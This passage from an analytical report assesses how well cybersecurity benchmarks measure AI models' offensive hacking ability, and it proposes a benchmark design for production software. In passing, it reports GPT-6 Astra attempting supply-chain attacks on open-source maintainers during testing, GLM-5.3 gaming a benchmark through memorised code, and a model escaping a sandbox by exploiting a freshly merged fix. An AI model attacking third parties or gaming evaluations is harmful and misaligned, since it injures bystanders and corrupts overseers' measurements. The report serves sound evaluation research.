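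A single index also assumes that models rank in the same order on challenges and real software, which is what a test of ranking should check. It gives each model only one ability, so if one model is better at browsers and another at operating systems, the formula treats the difference as noise. Yet in ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on the Linux kernel but worse overall. Someone could test whether rankings carry over by calculating one index from challenges alone and another from real flaws alone, then comparing the two orders. The comparison would work best for models from 2024 and 2025, before challenge scores bunched together near 100%.

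The index also mixes test conditions. Most entries use the success rate for a single attempt, but OpenAI's challenges allow up to 12 attempts and its simulated networks allow 16. Epoch AI also had to estimate the highest achievable score on some benchmarks. It used 65% for ExploitGym, for example, but reports that any estimate of 50% or more gives similar results.

Most of the fifteen benchmarks measure exploitation, so the index is weak evidence of which model is better at finding flaws. Epoch AI knows of no public discovery benchmark that the best models haven't saturated. The closest substitute is Anthropic's internal OSS-Fuzz test, in which Mythos Preview caused a crash 76.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% for Opus 4.8 and 80% for Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. These differences are much smaller than those on ExploitBench, so a model with a large lead in writing exploits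 may have only a modest lead in finding flaws.

### Training on one kind and testing on the other

If solving challenges and attacking real software need the same skills, practice at one should improve performance at the other. Nobody seems to have tested this properly, although two groups have each done half of the experiment.

Zhuo and colleagues at Amazon collected 658 old capture-the-flag challenges, had models attempt them, and kept 486 records of successful attempts. They then trained other models, from the Qwen3 family, on these records.

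| Test | Qwen3-32B before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| High-school challenges | 60.0% | 83.5% |
| NYU CTF Bench | 4.7% | 10.4% |
| Cybench | 5.0% | 17.5% |

These are large gains from fewer than 500 examples. But every test in the table consists of challenges, so the results show only that practice on some challenges helps with others. Even among challenges, the benefit varied, with the model gaining 23.5 percentage points on the problems for school pupils but less than six on the university-level ones.

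In *CyberFactory*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model on real flaws rather than challenges. They turned past flaws from open-source projects into tasks, recorded a stronger model's attempts at them, and trained Qwen 3.5 on the successful ones. The trained model, OpenAegis, reproduced 58.1% of the flaws in CyberGym within an hour each, compared with 29.6% for Qwen 3.5 before this training. They report no results on challenges, so the study doesn't show whether training on real flaws also improves challenge scores.

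It is even uncertain how far the training carried over to new flaws. Some of the training tasks come from ARVO, a public collection of flaws that OSS-Fuzz found, and so do 1,368 of CyberGym's 1,507 flaws. Yang and colleagues describe how they built their training set but don't mention removing CyberGym's flaws from it. If any were left in, OpenAegis was tested partly on flaws it had been trained on.

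Memory is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because training also changed how the model works. The trained model checked its evidence about once per task, which Qwen 3.5 almost never did. Yang and colleagues also gave another model, GLM 5.2, written instructions for the same method without training it. GLM 5.2 then solved 46.5% of the tasks in 15-minute attempts, compared with 43.3% in a single hour-long attempt without the instructions. That gain can't come from the CyberFactory training set, which GLM 5.2 never saw. It suggests that models can learn a working method, which could in principle carry over from challenges to real software.

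Other results point to limits on such transfer, even between skills that look closely related. When Wang and colleagues first ran CyberGym, they included three models specially trained to repair ordinary software bugs. None solved more than 2% of the tasks, although they did well on the repair test they had trained for.

Wang and colleagues also compared four agents, all running GPT-4.1. Two were designed for capture-the-flag challenges and two for general programming. All four had similar success rates on CyberGym, so being designed for challenges gave no visible advantage on real code. However, the agents tended to solve different tasks, and together they solved 18.4% of them, nearly twice the share that the best agent solved alone.

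Yang and colleagues have released OpenAegis, so anyone with enough computing power could complete the experiment at little cost by running it and Qwen 3.5 on Cybench. It would be better still to train one copy of a model on challenges and another on real flaws, then test each copy on both kinds of task.

### Why challenges may understate ability

Real software may be easier for an attacker than contest problems, although it has been treated as the harder test in the comparisons so far. This is because contest organisers look for problems that will separate the best teams from one another, while an attacker can give up on any program that proves difficult.

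Some contests are very hard. In 2025, Anthropic entered Claude in several, and it solved no problems at PlaidCTF or in the qualifying round for DEF CON. At an easier contest for technology companies, run by Airbnb, it solved 13 of 30 problems in the first hour, which put it in fourth place, but it solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th. Someone who saw the zero in the DEF CON qualifier could easily conclude that the AI models of early 2025 were no threat to real software.

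The main evidence against that impression is a 2025 search by Wang and colleagues, who ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on the latest versions of 431 open-source projects, with 1,748 programs in total. The agents received the code without a description, as at CyberGym's Level 0, but nobody knew beforehand whether the code contained vulnerabilities.

| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaws reproduced from a description | 9.4% | 22.0% (300 of the tasks) |
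| Crashes in current software | 16 | 56 |
| Zero-days confirmed by hand | 7 | 22 |

The two models found 25 distinct zero-days in total, four of which appear in both columns. OSS-Fuzz supports all the projects, so automated tools had also been testing them for flaws.

The low scores are consistent with the 25 zero-days because the models searched many programs. GPT-5 found about one zero-day for every 80 programs, and GPT-4.1 about one for every 250. On a benchmark, these rates would be scores of 1.3% and 0.4%, which most readers would see as failure. But attackers and maintainers care about the total number of zero-days found, which grows with the number of programs searched.

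The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws were within reach. GPT-4.1 found 4 of the 22 flaws that GPT-5 found, or 18%. If the two models had searched independently and every flaw had been equally easy to find, GPT-4.1's 7 finds would also be about 18% of all the reachable flaws, which makes the total about 39. The true number is probably higher, because both models used the same agent and tended to find the easy flaws.

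Agents found more zero-days by accident during the ordinary benchmark runs. In 759 attempts, agents that were supposed to reproduce a known flaw crashed the patched version of the program instead. CyberGym counted these attempts as failures. When Wang and colleagues tried the inputs from these attempts on the latest versions, 35 still caused a crash, and these crashes came from nine previously unknown flaws. (The paper's introduction gives ten, but nine fits its total of 34.) The flaws had been in the software for at least 969 days on average.

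Wang and colleagues conclude that CyberGym is a "reliable proxy" for real ability because GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.1 both on the benchmark and in the search for new flaws. With only two models, the two rankings would match half the time by chance. The gaps between the models are similar in size, though. GPT-5 reproduced 2.3 times as many known flaws as GPT-4.1 and found 3.1 times as many new ones.

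The search is only indirect evidence about capture-the-flag challenges, because CyberGym's tasks come from real software. It shows that an AI system can score low on known flaws and still find new ones. Applying that to challenges means also assuming that a low score there is just as uninformative. The search also found crashes rather than exploits. When the paper came out, 4 of the 34 zero-days had CVE entries and maintainers had patched 10.

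Still, the result weakens the case for treating failure on a benchmark as evidence that a model isn't yet dangerous. GPT-4.1 failed more than 90% of CyberGym's Level 1 tasks but found seven zero-days. Failure is reassuring only if a model must succeed often to do harm, and a model searching hundreds of programs for flaws can do harm with only a few successes.

Repeated attempts on the same target help little if the agent doesn't change. In *CyberEvolver*, going from 4 attempts per task to 16 raised the share of tasks solved at least once by only 1.4 percentage points on average, because an unchanged agent kept failing in the same places. When the system could rewrite its own instructions and tools after each failure, the share rose by another 13.6 percentage points with a similar number of attempts. An attacker therefore gains most from trying more targets or changing the approach between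 attempts.

### Results outside the benchmarks

Studies of people and of real networks should be a better guide than any comparison of benchmarks, but the available studies are hard to interpret.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the research organisation RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. In the trial, 157 participants, half of them with access to AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, attempted three chains of security challenges. In most comparisons, AI access made no statistically significant difference to whether participants completed a chain. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants. Half of the people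 with AI access had requests refused, which slowed some of them down.

A few months later, in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Their instructions were simple and required no security knowledge. Claude Code solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had up to eight hours.

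The retest used newer models that worked as agents and could run commands themselves, whereas participants in the earlier study had used chatbots and had to carry out the advice. The retest doesn't show how much each change contributed. In at least one case, a model built on progress another model had already made on the same target, so not every success was independent.

Sperisen and colleagues infer that novices may soon be able to exploit many unpatched systems, if they can't already. They may well be right, but the retest can't confirm this because it used the same kind of passive, purpose-built targets as other challenges. It is clearer evidence that a reassuring result can quickly become outdated, since the trial ended in January 2026 and its hardest tasks were easy by April.

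In 2025, Lin and colleagues avoided the problem of artificial targets by comparing AI agents, including their own, ARTEMIS, with professional security testers on a live network. Dahiya and colleagues summarise the result as 9 flaws found by AI agents and 49 by people, and present this as evidence that the agents fall far short. The totals don't support that conclusion by themselves, because they depend on how many people and agents took part and how long each worked. Several testers together will normally find more flaws than one agent, even if the agent does better than most of them individually. A fair comparison would give the number of flaws per tester or per hour, and the share of reports that were false.

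The largest real-world change came during Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 notable organisations and found that they were 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026, when the project began, and 262% above it in May. These counts may still rise, because flaws often enter the public catalogue some time after their discovery.

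Epoch AI warns that spending rose at the same time. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and OpenAI had its own programme. The total number of flaws found depends partly on spending, so only the number found per dollar is evidence about the model. If spending on these searches doubled, they found about 80% more flaws per dollar than before, but if it rose tenfold, they found 64% fewer. Even a fall in flaws found per dollar wouldn't show that the new model was no better, because later flaws in the same software cost more to find.

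The partners' own accounts don't settle the question either. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that models including Mythos Preview had done the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks. Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, but said it had found no new classes of flaw. Both had received free access, and neither account includes a comparison with an older model given the same code and budget.

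A comparison with an equal budget would also be the fairest test of the challenge scores. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both solved every Cybench challenge that Anthropic gave them, so their scores predict that they would find the same number of flaws. If Mythos Preview found clearly more flaws for the same money in code that neither model had searched before, the scores would have failed to reflect a difference that matters to anyone who has to patch software.

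## What a benchmark on production software needs

Running Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on the same unsearched code with the same budget would show how the two models compare. To repeat the comparison for every new model, evaluators need a benchmark. Production software is awkward to use as one because it keeps changing and nobody has a complete list of its flaws. The closer a benchmark gets to production software, the less convenient it is than capture-the-flag challenges.

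### Eight requirements and their costs

The targets should be real programs, set up the way their users run them. Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, which introduces a benchmark of the same name, points out that in the deployed configuration, flawed code may never run or an attacker's input may not reach it. Setting up such targets takes a lot of work. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark whose builders went through about 2,500 sources and 448 CVEs and kept only 23 flaws with working exploits.

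A test network can take months to build. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke it in all 12 attempts. Even this network differed from a real one. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI turned off a Windows feature that protects login credentials because it didn't work well in nested virtual machines. A router setting also unintentionally let the models reach internal services from the start.

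Agents should get no hint about where to look, since GPT-4.1 was 2.7 times as likely to succeed on CyberGym when given a short description of the flaw. But if evaluators don't know of a flaw in the software, they can't guarantee that a solution exists, so nobody knows the highest possible score.

The benchmark should include many kinds of flaws. Fuzzers found all the flaws in CyberGym and CyberGym-E2E, so both leave out most missing permission checks and faulty business rules. Each flaw of these kinds needs its own success check, or a person or a model to judge the result.

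The flaws should also be too recent for any tested model to have read about them. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected contamination and built a replacement from 20 V8 flaws disclosed more recently. With only 20 flaws, a score of 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Planting new flaws in old code may not solve the problem, because a model that remembers the original code can notice what has changed. When Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on flaws planted in open-source code, remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

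A benchmark needs to score finding, triggering and exploiting a flaw separately. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a scoring system that keeps distinct abilities apart. This requires extra runs, because if an agent never finds a flaw, evaluators can't tell how well it would have exploited it. They have to start some runs by giving the agent the flaw's location and others by giving it a working crash.

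Evaluators also need code with no known flaws so that they can count false reports. Such code may still contain unknown flaws, so experts have to check each report before counting it as false. Checking 200 reports at an hour each takes 200 hours, and if half are right, the estimated share of correct reports has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points.

A score at a single budget can also be misleading. Working with Irregular, AISI found that recent models can productively use token budgets 10 to 50 times larger, whereas earlier models soon stopped improving. Testing at $10, $100 and $1,000 per task would show whether a model is still improving as the budget grows, but the $1,000 runs could cost nine times as much as the other two combined.

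Finally, evaluators have to contain the agents and disclose what they find. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes one reason for containment. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they depend on, so an agent that tries one on the open internet could harm people who have nothing to do with the test. AISI gave agents no internet access for Zero Energy. This also stops them from downloading answers, but it removes documentation and tools that a real attacker would have.

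The benchmark gradually becomes less useful as flaws are disclosed. OpenAI's agents found two zero-days while working on its 20 V8 flaws, and OpenAI began reporting them to the maintainers. Once a patch is public, an agent with internet access can look up the answer. Delaying the report would preserve the task but leave users exposed. Offline testing avoids much of this conflict. If evaluators keep a copy of the unpatched version, it remains a fair test of discovery for any model whose training data ended before the disclosure. Evaluators also now know that the task has a solution.

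### FrontierCyber

Irregular spent six months building FrontierCyber and published the first version of its design in June 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026). Each challenge has an environment, an objective and a configuration. The environment is the system to attack, such as a phone or a database, and the objective is a fixed outcome, such as reading the phone's contacts. The configuration sets the agent's access, tools and budget. In one challenge, the agent controls an app with no special permissions on a real phone and has to copy a file from the Downloads folder. Irregular does not plant flaws in the system or suggest a route to the objective.

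Success still depends on a flag, a value hidden in the environment that the agent should be able to obtain only by achieving the objective, so nobody has to judge whether a crash matters. Irregular also adds markers to detect partial progress. For example, it installs an app with a unique name on a phone, because a web browser has no legitimate way to learn which other apps are installed. If the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past the browser's limits, even if it never achieves the objective.

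Nobody knows in advance how hard an unsolved system will be, so Irregular predicts each challenge's difficulty from features such as its programming language, how much scrutiny it has already had and how strong its defences are. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on the same snapshot, a version of the whole benchmark from a particular date.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
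|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 (15%) | 86 (38%) |

The predictions were almost no help in identifying which challenges Sol could solve, since its success rate was about the same on Easy, Medium and Hard. Astra did much better on Easy challenges than on the rest, but it also did somewhat better on Hard than on Medium. Socket counts seven Elite challenges, which leaves 219 for the other three bands, so the gap between Medium and Hard could easily be chance. The zero success rate on Elite is also weak evidence, since a model with a 40% chance of solving each of the seven challenges would still fail all of them about 3% of the time.

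Irregular plans to use the results to correct its difficulty estimates. Until then, the number of challenges a model solves is more informative than their difficulty band. The improvement from 34 to 86 is large enough to be convincing despite most doubts about the details.

Irregular's earlier *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports a lower score for Sol, 19 of 197 challenges (9.6%). The suite had changed by the time Sol was compared with Astra, and real systems can become easier to attack as people publish new techniques. General improvements in the test set-up seem a less likely explanation for Sol's higher score in that comparison, because its average scores on Irregular's small stand-alone tasks fell between the two assessments, for example from 91% to 85% in vulnerability research. Comparing Astra's 38% with Sol's 9.6% would suggest a fourfold improvement,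 but on the same snapshot it was 2.5-fold.

Irregular warns that even two runs on one snapshot aren't comparable if months separate them. Sometimes even an hour matters. In one challenge, Sol had to run code outside a sandbox. It found a fix in the software's public repository that a developer had merged 55 minutes before the test began. The installed version didn't have the fix yet, so Sol worked out what it repaired and built an exploit. Sol captured the flag five hours after the merge, and the fixed version came out four days later. An attacker could do the same, so the success is real. But the fix led Sol to the flaw, and an offline run would have tested whether Sol could find it without that help.

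FrontierCyber comes closest to the conditions of a real attack, but it has several weaknesses. Its totals combine challenges that require finding a new flaw with challenges that use a known one. Irregular labels the two types but doesn't separate them in the results above. In a browser challenge that Astra solved, Irregular had disabled the content sandbox, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw. The results for Sol are "best-harness" rates, meaning they come from whichever agent software did best. Since a flag confirms only successful attacks, the benchmark doesn't measure how many false reports a model would send to a maintainer.

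### SWE-Test

*SWE-Test* avoids the uncertainty about whether a solution exists by asking the agent to make a program take a particular branch instead of finding a flaw. A branch is a point at which the program does one thing or another depending on its input. For example, a font program might take a branch only if one table in a font file is longer than another. The agent receives the source code and the branch's location, and has to write an input that makes the program take that branch.

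Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind CyberGym-E2E, collected these branches for *SWE-Test* by running a fuzzer. Whenever the fuzzer produced an input that reached a branch for the first time, they saved the branch as a possible task and hid the input. Every task therefore has a solution that a model is unlikely to have read. The main set contains 60 tasks from 16 C and C++ programs.

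Agents attempted each task with and without feedback on how close their input had come. The averages below are for seven models, all using Claude Code.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the function containing the branch | 62.6% | 75.2% |
| Took the branch, once there | 30.8% | 48.4% |
| Took the branch overall | 19.3% | 36.4% |

The overall rate is the product of the two rates above it, so the results show where agents fail. More attempts failed at the branch after reaching its function than failed to reach the function. The best model, Qwen3.8-Max, succeeded on 55.0% of the tasks with feedback and 50.0% without. The study included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so it gives little evidence of how the strongest systems would do.

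CyberGym-E2E doesn't measure whether an agent that knows where a flaw is can trigger it. SWE-Test comes close to measuring this, but most of its branches are harmless, so an agent can score 100% without noticing that any code is wrong. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the task is a proxy. The set also excludes any branch that the fuzzer couldn't reach, and a language model may have the most to add on those branches.

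A separate mode, Online Arena, does test discovery. Agents start with the inputs that a fuzzer has collected over 72 hours and spend 12 hours trying to reach new code and find bugs. In 11 programs, five models found 13 distinct bugs, though not all of these are necessarily security flaws. Models are scored by coverage, the share of the program that their inputs cause to run. For each measure of coverage, the score is

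(final coverage − starting coverage) / (100 − starting coverage),

with coverage in per cent. If a fuzzer had covered 60% of a program and an agent raised this to 70%, the agent would score 0.25.

Ranking the five models by coverage gave almost the same order as ranking them by bugs found, with only two neighbours swapped. Only 5 of the 120 possible orders would match at least that closely. The link was looser within a single program, where a model could run more of the code without noticing more bugs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained the most coverage in CPython, which runs Python programs, but found no bugs there, while Qwen3.8-Max-Preview gained less and found two.

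The choice of agent software changed scores as much as the choice of model. Qwen3.7-Max succeeded on 30.0% of the tasks with Claude Code, 13.3% with Qwen Coder, 1.7% with Codex and none with Terminus 2, a general-purpose agent. A benchmark that lets every developer choose its own agent software compares models and agent software together, which is fine if its documentation states this.

### Flaws from a company's own records

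*Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) describes tasks that Airbnb built from flaws in its own code. Bounty hunters, outside testers and the company's engineers had reported the flaws, and each record links to the change that fixed the flaw. The researchers required each flaw to be present just before that change and gone just after it, so they had a model compare the two versions and kept only the clear cases.

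In 49 cases, the agent searched code that already contained a known flaw. In another 40, it reviewed the pull request (a proposed change to the code) that had introduced the flaw. GPT-5.5 then judged whether acting on the agent's reports would have substantially fixed the flaw.

| Model | Found in the pull request (40) | Found in existing code (49) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 71.4% |
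| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 36.7% |

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri treat only one difference as firmly established, GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 on pull requests. They don't list a test of the gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on existing code, which is almost as wide. The same method gives that gap a p-value of about 0.0006, well below their threshold of 0.007. Sonnet 4.6's lead over GPT-5.5 on existing code could be chance, but it could also be understated, because GPT-5.5 graded its own work.

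The search of existing code is also easier than it sounds, because the agent's instructions list the modified files, presumably those that the fix changed, and include examples of flaws common at Airbnb. A score of 71% is therefore more comparable to the detection rate in HoF-Bench, where models also knew which files to read, than to the chance of finding a flaw in the whole codebase.

A benchmark that measures only recall lets a model raise its score by reporting more flaws. When Sonnet 4.6 missed the known flaw in existing code, it reported five others on average. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri describe these as real security issues, but their method did not include checking them. Instructions also affect how much a model reports. For pull requests, they told the agents to prefer missing a theoretical problem to raising a false alarm, and Opus 4.7 returned an empty report in 12 of the 40 cases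 without opening a file. Unless a benchmark also measures precision, nobody can tell whether a low score comes from poor detection or from caution.

Shi and colleagues object to measuring recall against any list of known flaws, because no one can know the complete list and an agent gets no credit for finding a flaw that isn't on it. The objection is right if someone reads 71% as the share of all Airbnb's flaws that the agent found. It matters less to Airbnb, which wants to know how often an agent would have caught a flaw before someone reported it. Airbnb's private records are also useful because outside models are unlikely to have trained on the code, and because many of the flaws are permission errors of a kind that fuzzers miss. But because the records are private, other researchers can't rerun the test.

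| Requirement | FrontierCyber | SWE-Test | Airbnb's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real code as deployed | Mostly, with some protections off | Real programs, each in a container | Real code, which the agent reads but doesn't run |
| No location hints | Yes | Only in Online Arena | No |
| Many kinds of flaw | Yes | No flaws in the main set | Yes, with many permission errors |
| Fresh flaws | Yes, except in known-flaw challenges | Unpublished answers in familiar code | Private code |
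| Separate stages | Partial credit | Reaching the function, then the branch | Finding only |
| Code with no known flaws | Yes, but no count of false reports | No count of false reports | No |
| Several budgets | One rate per model | One time limit, with reasoning effort varied for one model | One limit of 60 rounds |
| Containment and disclosure | Controlled networks, reports to vendors | Containers with internet access | Read-only tools, flaws already fixed |

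None of the three measures false reports, although a maintainer who has to read the output would probably ask about them first.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

Evaluators can estimate the number of unknown flaws from the overlap between two searches, as in the estimate of 39 reachable flaws from GPT-4.1's and GPT-5's searches. Biologists count fish in the same way. Suppose two independent searches of a program find 30 and 20 flaws, with 12 in common. The second search found 12 of the first search's 30 flaws, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the flaws in the program, its 20 finds imply a total of 50. In general,

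estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers found by each search and m is the overlap. The searches found 38 distinct flaws together, so about 12 would remain. Even if the assumptions hold, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from 38 to about 64.

The assumptions rarely hold, because some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose the program contains 120 flaws, 20 easy and 100 hard. The first search finds 75% of the easy ones and 15% of the hard ones, or 15 + 15 = 30. The second finds 75% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones, or 15 + 5 = 20. The expected overlap is 12 flaws, made up of 20 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 11.25 easy ones and 100 × 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.75 hard ones. These are the same results as before, so the estimate is again 50, but 82 flaws remain unfound instead of 12.

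Both searches find many of the same easy flaws, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate of the total too low. The estimate of 39 has this bias, as would any estimate from two similar models. Pairing a language model with a fuzzer or a human team should reduce the bias. If each is good at finding what the other misses, the overlap could be too small and the estimate too high. Someone also has to decide when two reports describe the same flaw. Mistakenly counting 10 shared flaws instead of 12 would raise the estimate from 50 to 60.

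### How many tasks are enough

A benchmark score is an estimate based on a sample of tasks. If the tasks are independent, the standard error of a score p on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n). At a score of 50%, the standard error is 7.9 percentage points on Cybench, which has 40 tasks, and 1.6 points on CyberGym-E2E, which has 920. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score.

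But CyberGym-E2E's 920 flaws come from only 139 projects. An agent that can build one project and understand its file format has an advantage on every flaw in it, so the results within a project tend to agree. If each project supplies s tasks and the correlation between results in the same project is ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (s − 1)ρ).

With 920/139 = 6.6 tasks per project and a correlation of 0.3 between tasks from the same project, the standard error rises by a factor of 1.64, from 1.6 to about 2.7 points. The 920 tasks then give about as much precision as 340 independent ones. The true standard error would be larger if a few projects supplied most of the flaws.

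The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, but results do vary widely between programs. On SWE-Test with feedback, the seven models using Claude Code succeeded on 60% of the tasks from PHP and 61% of those from libxml2, which reads a common data format, but 7% of those from HarfBuzz, which arranges text. If the correlation is 0.3, a score on SWE-Test's 60 tasks from 16 programs would have a standard error of about 8.7 points, so Qwen3.8-Max's true score could be anywhere from 38% to 72%.

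Adding more flaws from the same projects does little to reduce the standard error. An unlimited number from CyberGym-E2E's 139 projects would lower it only from 2.7 to 2.3 points. A benchmark of 400 tasks spread over 200 projects would have a standard error of 2.9 points, with fewer than half as many tasks as CyberGym-E2E. All 41 flaws in ExploitBench come from V8, so no statistical correction can turn its scores into an estimate for mail servers.

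Comparisons between models are often more reliable than individual scores, because when models attempt the same tasks, the evaluators' choice of tasks affects their scores in similar ways. Astra leads Sol by 23 points on FrontierCyber, and treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of 4 points for the difference. FrontierCyber's challenges are probably somewhat clustered, since it sets different objectives on the same systems and one flaw may help with several. Even if its 226 challenges provided only as much information as 75 independent ones, the lead would still be more than three standard errors.

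### A specification

A benchmark that met the eight requirements could follow these rules:

1. Choose 200 widely used programs from different projects, including C infrastructure, web applications, databases and phone apps. Run each one as its users do, with its standard protections on.
2. Set two tasks per program. For one, use an old version with a flaw that no tested model can have read about. For the other, use the current version, which has no known flaw.
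3. Give the agent an objective, such as reading a protected file, and tell it that there may be no way to achieve it. Don't reveal the location or kind of any flaw.
4. Repeat the known-flaw tasks with the location given, then with a working demonstration given, and publish separate rates for finding, triggering and exploiting.
5. Let agents report flaws that they can't exploit. Have experts check a random 200 reports from each model and publish the share that are right.
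6. Run every task at $10 and $100, and a random 100 tasks at $1,000.
7. Test all models offline in the same month, on the same copies and with the same agent software. List results with developers' own agent software separately.
8. Publish how far the flaws found by different searchers overlap, and include a fuzzer and a human team on some programs. Treat the estimated total as a probable minimum.
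9. Send each confirmed zero-day to the maintainers within days, and withhold details until users have had time to update.
10. Retire a known-flaw task for any model whose training data ends after the flaw became public.

If agents spent their full budgets, the runs from code alone would cost $144,000 per model. Repeating the known-flaw tasks from two more starting points, at $100 per run, would add $40,000. The total is a lot for a university but less than a sixth of what OpenAI spent on its search of the Linux kernel. Building the known-flaw tasks would take 1,000 to 4,800 hours if each took as long as a CVE-Bench task.

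New flaws may be harder to obtain than funding. CyberGym's source supplied 139 in nine months, all found by fuzzing and many from the same projects. Companies' private records would help, but Airbnb's yielded only 49 usable cases, so the organisers would need many companies willing to share descriptions of their past mistakes. Starting with a smaller version of 50 programs would be more realistic. Its standard error would be about 5.7 points, but it could still detect large differences between models.

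### What small challenges are still useful for

Capture-the-flag challenges can reveal basic faults in minutes, such as an agent that can't open a terminal, so developers can fix them before spending $184,000 on tests against production software. A strong model that suddenly fails on Cybench probably has a broken set-up. Irregular also recommends older benchmarks for comparing smaller models, checking that a new version hasn't lost an ability, and measuring particular skills.

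Irregular's small tasks show how informative it can be to measure a single skill. Between Sol and Astra, the number of FrontierCyber challenges solved rose from 34 to 86, but the average score on the small tasks about evading detection rose only from 51% to 52%. Readers couldn't have learned this from FrontierCyber's total, because its challenges don't yet penalise an agent for setting off alarms. A company that relies on its security team to notice intruders would want both numbers.
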